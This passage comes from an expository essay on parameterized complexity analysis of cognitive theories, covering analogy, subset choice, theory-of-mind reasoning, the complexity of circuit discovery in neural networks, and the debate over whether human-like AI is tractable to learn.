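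The first and last results together give a complete intractability map for the five parameters h, a, f, s and o. Of their 31 non-empty subsets, the 16 that contain o are tractable and the other 15 are intractable, so {o} is the only source of intractability among them. The map for the whole list of parameters was still unfinished. Wareham's proposal lists completing it as one of his first goals, followed by possible revisions of the theory.

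The second result counts against the conjecture about flatness. If flatness were responsible for the difficulty, the problem would become tractable when n/h was small, and it doesn't. A network can be hard without being flat by this measure, because adding a tall chain of unrelated predicates to a flat network makes the ratio small without simplifying the original part. The refutation depends on n/h being a fair measure of what Falkenhainer and colleagues meant by flatness, and van Rooij and colleagues chose that measure themselves. It also doesn't rule out that flat networks were especially slow for the 1989 program.

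The positive result for n₁ contradicts the suggestion that the number of nodes matters little, but it is nearly trivial, because the whole input is small if the larger network is small. The number of nodes in the smaller network is a more interesting parameter, because people may compare a simple situation with a complicated one. The result for this parameter is negative, even with r, h, a and p added to the set.

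That negative result conflicts with the paper's convention that a letter without a subscript refers to whichever network has the larger value. If the larger network had few predicates, each with few arguments, only a few objects could take part in any relation. One could ignore the rest, and the problem would be tractable. The natural way to avoid the contradiction is to take r, h, a and p as properties of the smaller network. They are then small whenever n₂ is, so the result means that a small n₂ is not enough to make the problem tractable.

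### Why the number of objects matters

The last result is the most useful because a network can have few objects but many predicates. A long story about two people may contain hundreds of relations between them, and relations between those relations. The result implies that the time needed to match such a story with another story about two people does not grow exponentially with the story's size.

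The reason is easiest to see when predicates match only predicates of the same name and neither network contains the same statement twice. Once the objects have been matched, each first-order predicate has at most one possible partner, the one with the same name that applies to the corresponding objects. Each second-order predicate then has at most one possible partner, and so on up the network. The only real choice is therefore how to match the objects. Two objects can be matched with two others in 7 ways if some may remain unmatched, and six objects with six others in 13,327 ways.

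Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the number of objects gives a simple explanation of the program's behaviour. The solar system and the atom have 2 objects each, while the composer and general examples have 6 each. The number of nodes could also account for hard inputs, but it includes predicates that the explanation doesn't need. Their account fits both examples and, unlike the earlier conjectures, is supported by a proof. But two examples are a weak test, and the theorems, which describe how running time grows on large inputs, can't by themselves establish why a particular program was slower on a network of 11 nodes.

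The authors also take their results as a warning about intuition. They cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people estimated the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8 at about 500, when the correct answer is 40,320. It is presumably even harder to guess which part of a complicated structure causes such growth.

A defender of Gentner's theory can now claim that people compute her function for situations with few objects. To support this, they need evidence that the situations people compare have few objects, and a defensible way of counting them. An orchestra can be one object or eighty, depending on how a person represents it, so the theorist has to identify that representation correctly before the parameter has a definite value.

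Even with such evidence, people might be computing some other function. Van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005) point out in *Sources of complexity in subset choice* that a theoretically plausible psychological model "need not be veridical". Experiments can help decide which function people compute, and for analogy the Radboud thesis *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* (2015) derived predictions about human reasoning from parameterized complexity.

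### Choosing a subset

The 2005 article grew out of a chapter of van Rooij's dissertation, in which the result of the analysis depends on which of two closely related parameters one chooses. The chapter is about choosing several things at once, such as pizza toppings or party guests. Twenty toppings allow more than a million selections. In a model by Peter Fishburn and Irving LaValle, the value of a selection is the sum of the values of its items, plus an amount for each pair that goes well together and minus an amount for each pair that goes badly together.

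Van Rooij begins with a simple version in which every chosen item adds 1 to a selection's value and every clash between two chosen items subtracts 1. The problem is to decide whether some selection has a value of at least p. She proves that this problem is W[1]-hard for p by a reduction from Independent Set. If a selection contains a clash, dropping one of the two items removes its value of 1 and at least one penalty of 1, so the total does not fall. One can repeat this until no clashes remain. A selection with a value of at least p therefore exists exactly when there are p items with no clashes among them.

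The second parameter, q, is p minus the value of choosing everything. It measures how much more valuable the selection has to be than the full set of items. Suppose there are ten possible guests, one of whom clashes with each of the other nine. Inviting everyone is worth 10 − 9 = 1, and leaving out that one guest is worth 9. A host who wants a value of 9 has a q of 8, although only one person has to stay away. So q can differ from the number of items rejected.

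The same problem is fixed-parameter tractable for q. In any clashing pair, one can reject at least one item without loss. The procedure takes such a pair and tries rejecting each item in turn, but only if the rejection improves the total. Each rejection brings the value at least 1 closer to the target, so there are at most q levels of choices and the running time is on the order of 2^q × n. A better algorithm, based on work by Stege, van Rooij and others, reduces the running time to the order of 1.151^q + q × n. The task is therefore manageable for a large set of items if the chooser wants only a modest improvement on taking everything.

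The result for q still holds if some clashes are worse than others. If the items differ in value, however, the problem becomes W[1]-hard for q. Van Rooij adds the largest value of any single item as a second parameter. Together, the two parameters make the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but neither does so alone, so they form a source of intractability.

She also considered clashes that arise only when three or more items are combined, as when any two of three guests get on but all three together quarrel. She proved this version fixed-parameter tractable by adding a third parameter, the largest number of items involved in a single clash. She could not determine whether the third parameter was necessary, so she left open whether the source of intractability was the original two parameters or all three.

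## How the method spread in cognitive science and reached AI

In about 2009, Wareham could still credit every parameterized analysis of a cognitive theory to himself, van Rooij and their co-authors. Over the next ten years, he and van Rooij taught the method to others. Van Rooij lists a master's course on cognition and complexity at Radboud University from 2009 and a short course in Osnabrück, Germany, in 2012. She also helped organise two seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In 2011, 35 people met there to discuss problem solving. In 2014, 45 people discussed problem solving under limited resources at the second seminar, which Wareham also helped organise. In 2013, he and van Rooij gave a one-day tutorial with Mark Blokpoel and Johan Kwisthout at the Cognitive Science Society's meeting in Berlin. The same four people wrote the textbook *Cognition and Intractability*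 (2019), which teaches both classical and parameterized analysis.

Most of the people known to have used the method on cognitive theories studied or wrote with one of the founders. Blokpoel completed his doctorate under van Rooij in 2015, with Wareham as a co-supervisor, and Kwisthout was van Rooij's postdoctoral researcher. The founders' old mentor, Michael Fellows, was the first author of a 2012 analysis of abduction (inferring an explanation from observations) that the textbook cites.

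The tractable cognition thesis seems to have spread more widely than the proof techniques. Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024), in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, treat tractability as one of several constraints on cognitive theories, along with whether a capacity could have evolved and whether anyone could learn it. Zeppi, in *The mind as a complex matter*, applies the thesis to questions in philosophy. Using the thesis this way takes much less training than proving that a problem is W[1]-hard, which may be why the proofs still come from a small group.

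### Communication and other minds

In 2011 van Rooij, Wareham and four co-authors argued that whether intentional communication is computationally easy or difficult depends on the situation. Blokpoel and colleagues' *Recipient design in human communication* (2012) discusses recipient design, the tailoring of a message to the person who will receive it. In their example, someone asked the way to a supermarket may use simpler words if the stranger asking has a foreign accent, or give driving directions if the stranger is in a car. Researchers disagree about how often people tailor messages in this way and about the mechanism behind it.

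Their model didn't include beliefs about other people's beliefs. Many psychologists suspect that such beliefs make theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, computationally intractable. People find "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns" harder than a statement about Murat alone, and several studies found that performance drops markedly at the fourth level of nesting. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) examined whether the number of levels, which they call the order, is a source of intractability.

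Their model represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and specifies which worlds each person considers possible. Each update adds a step and lists the events that may have happened in it. In a well-known psychological test, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The possible events in this step are that the marble stays in the basket or that Anne moves it without Sally knowing. The input is the initial situation, a series of updates and a statement such as "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket". The output is whether the statement is true after the last update.

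Van de Pol and colleagues proved this problem PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. The authors then considered seven parameters:

- the number of people,
- the number of basic facts that can be true or false,
- the number of updates, u,
- the largest number of possible events in an update, e,
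- the largest size of an event's preconditions,
- the size of the statement,
- the order of the statement.

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of updates (u) and the number of possible events per update (e) together, but not for either alone, so {e, u} is a source of intractability. Each update can multiply the number of worlds by e, so u updates can multiply it by eᵘ. Twenty updates with two possible events each can turn one world into more than a million.

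Restricting the order doesn't prevent this growth. The problem is NP-hard even for one person and statements of order one, because a series of uncertain events can produce a separate world for every way of setting the variables in a Satisfiability problem. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the difficulty probably lies in reasoning about change, which isn't specific to social life.

Their proofs settle 113 of the 127 non-empty parameter sets. The 32 sets that contain both e and u are tractable, and 81 others are intractable. The remaining 14 are open, so the order could still matter in combination with at least three other parameters. The authors suggest that people seldom consider many steps or many possible events at once, but acknowledge that this needs testing.

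Intuition can also make a tractable problem look hard. A listener could divide a stream of 100 sounds into words in 2⁹⁹ ways. Yet if each possible segment has a score and the best division is the one with the highest total, a fast procedure can find it. The procedure finds the best division of the first sound, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, reusing the earlier answers each time. For 100 sounds, it considers only 5,050 segments. In 2023, Federico Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij used segmentation as a case study of such intuitions about search spaces. A different rule for what counts as the best division could make the task much harder, so researchers have to analyse the exact problem.

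### Evidence from people

If people compute Gentner's analogy function only when there are few objects, they should do worse as the number of objects grows. The Radboud thesis *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* tested this prediction by having participants match squares across a divided screen. With more squares, participants took longer and their matches were less optimal.

The result is consistent with the FPT-cognition thesis but supports it only weakly. Almost any theory predicts that people will be slower and less accurate with more items, including theories on which the task takes polynomial time. A sharper test would keep the number of objects small while adding many relations between them. Van Rooij's account implies that this should hurt performance much less than adding objects.

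Jakub Szymanik and Rineke Verbrugge's survey, *Tractability and the computational mind*, covers evidence on how people learn categories defined by logical rules, understand sentences and reason about one another. In one case of social reasoning, it reports a mismatch between human and computational difficulty. This needn't refute the tractable cognition thesis, which concerns how resource demands grow with the input, because people may find a small problem hard for other reasons, such as limited working memory. Van de Pol and colleagues make the same distinction to explain how higher-order reasoning could be difficult without being a source of intractability. But the distinction also makes the thesis harder to test, because people's performance on small problems is weak evidence of how resource demands grow.

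### From minds to AI models

In *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, Besold and Robere (2013) proposed extending the FPT-cognition thesis to AI models of cognitive capacities, which they called the "Tractable AGI thesis". They thought it could help researchers decide which models deserve more work, and noted that AI researchers had largely ignored the original thesis. Robert Robere had written a paper on analogy with Wareham and van Rooij the year before.

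They drew attention to the theorem that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when it has a kernelization, a polynomial-time procedure that shrinks any input to an equivalent one whose size depends only on the parameter. For example, a person may want to drop at most k weekend activities so that the rest don't clash. Any activity that clashes with more than k others must be dropped, because keeping it would mean dropping all of those others. Each remaining activity then clashes with at most k others, so k further drops can remove at most k² clashes. If more than k² clashes are left, the answer is no. Otherwise, the remaining problem has at most k² clashes, however long the original list was.

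Besold and Robere suggested that kernelization might explain how people simplify hard problems before solving them. The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but that isn't evidence that people use one. The shrunken problem may also still be large.

Wareham himself moved into engineering. His *Research Interests* lists analyses of robot teams, self-reconfiguring software and machines that learn from demonstrations. But his most prominent work on AI is about understanding the inner workings of neural networks.

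### Finding circuits in neural networks

To explain how a trained network produces a behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for that behaviour. Their automated methods are heuristics. One algorithm, by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour changes little. Different methods often find different circuits, and some of these circuits don't reproduce the network's behaviour faithfully.

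Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard the underlying problems are. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks whose neurons are arranged in layers, with each layer passing its output to the next. These are also components of transformers, the networks behind large language models. Adolfi and colleagues defined each kind of search as a computational problem. Most of the problems have a local version, which concerns particular inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input.

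The table gives their main results. "Tractable" here means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means no polynomial-time procedure exists unless P = NP.

| Problem | What one looks for | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | A limited number of neurons that produce the network's output on their own | Hard | Hard |
| Ablation | A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
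| Clamping | A limited number of neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | Hard | Hard |
| Patching | A limited number of neurons that produce another input's output when given their activity from that input | Hard | Hard |
| Necessary circuit | A limited number of neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | Hard | Hard |
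| Gnostic neurons | Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Tractable | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't do without | Tractable | Open |
| Quasi-minimal patching | A set of neurons of any size that works for patching, with one neuron it can't do without | Tractable | Open |

The analysis of sufficient circuits covers twelve parameters. Five describe the network: the number of layers, the number of input neurons, the number of output neurons, the largest weight (the strength of a connection) and the largest bias (a constant added to a neuron's input). The other seven describe the circuit and include its total number of neurons. The problem is W[1]-hard even for all twelve together, and therefore for every subset of them. Making a network shallow, for example, isn't enough to make the problem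 tractable.

The twelve parameters don't include the width of the network's layers. A network with few layers, all of them narrow, is small enough that one can try every circuit. The hard cases must therefore involve wide layers. There are a huge number of ways to choose even a few neurons from a wide layer, much as there are to choose k points in Dominating Set. Language models have thousands of neurons in a layer, so these results give little reason to expect that a simple restriction would make the problem easy.

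The local version of the robustness problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the set of neurons under suspicion is small. Adolfi and colleagues write in their main text that this also holds for the global version, but according to their table of results, the number of input neurons must also be small. The table's version is more plausible, because the global problem requires a guarantee for every possible input.

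The need to consider every input also makes global sufficient circuits harder to find than local ones. Researchers can check a local circuit by running it on the given input and comparing its output with the full network's. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so nobody can check a global circuit by running it on all of them. The paper proves that the global problem is complete for a class above NP, whereas the local one is NP-complete. Because the local problem is in NP, researchers can translate it into Satisfiability and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. The paper suggests that this gap partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

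Approximation isn't a general solution either. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds, such as finding a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one, and ruled out all five for sufficient circuits. They also proved that counting the sufficient circuits is intractable, which makes it hard to tell whether a heuristic is likely to find one by chance.

Quasi-minimal circuits are their main constructive proposal. A simple procedure shows why the local version is tractable. It starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the last removal form a sufficient circuit, and that circuit needs the last neuron removed. It may still contain many useless neurons. Continuing to remove neurons one at a time won't reliably find the smallest circuit, because removing either of two neurons may change the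 output while removing both leaves it unchanged.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that Conmy's algorithm gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that researchers are disappointed when they expect more from it. This explanation is reasonable, but the theorems can't establish it for any particular network because they concern the hardest networks one could construct. Training may produce networks whose structure makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

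Other researchers soon cited the paper in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), which studies when explanations can be computed efficiently; *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees; and *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the hardness of circuit discovery to the requirement that a circuit be minimal. Without some such requirement, the problem would be easy, since the whole network is always a sufficient circuit. But Adolfi and colleagues mostly studied circuits of limited size. They left open how hard it is to find a circuit of any size from which no set of neurons can be removed.

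### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a broader claim about AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition by learning from data is intractable. Wareham was not one of the six authors, and the argument uses a classical reduction with no parameters.

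In the problem they define, AI-by-Learning, a learner is given a source of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. The learner must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. It doesn't even have to succeed in finding one every time.

The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a set of example questions with yes-or-no answers, along with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which is true. A fast learner that worked for every source of examples would solve this problem, because we could run it and test whether the program it found beat guessing. So, on standard assumptions, no such learner exists.

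Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof needs a learner that works for every source a fast program can sample from, whereas human behaviour is a single, highly structured source. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. He points out that if the argument worked, one could replace human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them, although machines have done so since 2012. The same substitution would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

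Van Rooij and colleagues presented their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave their imaginary engineer ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder by allowing arbitrary data sources. He claims only that nobody has proved that human-like AI can't be learned.

His objection is convincing, and it matches van Rooij's own view that a function can be intractable in general but tractable for the inputs people encounter. Learning may likewise be intractable for arbitrary sources but feasible for human behaviour, especially if the learner's design suits that kind of data.

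By late 2026, AI systems that learned largely from human-made data could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. The theorem excludes only a fast learner that works for every source, so it is consistent with these achievements and sets no limit on what such systems can learn from human data. To prove such a limit, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that this behaviour in particular is intractable to learn.
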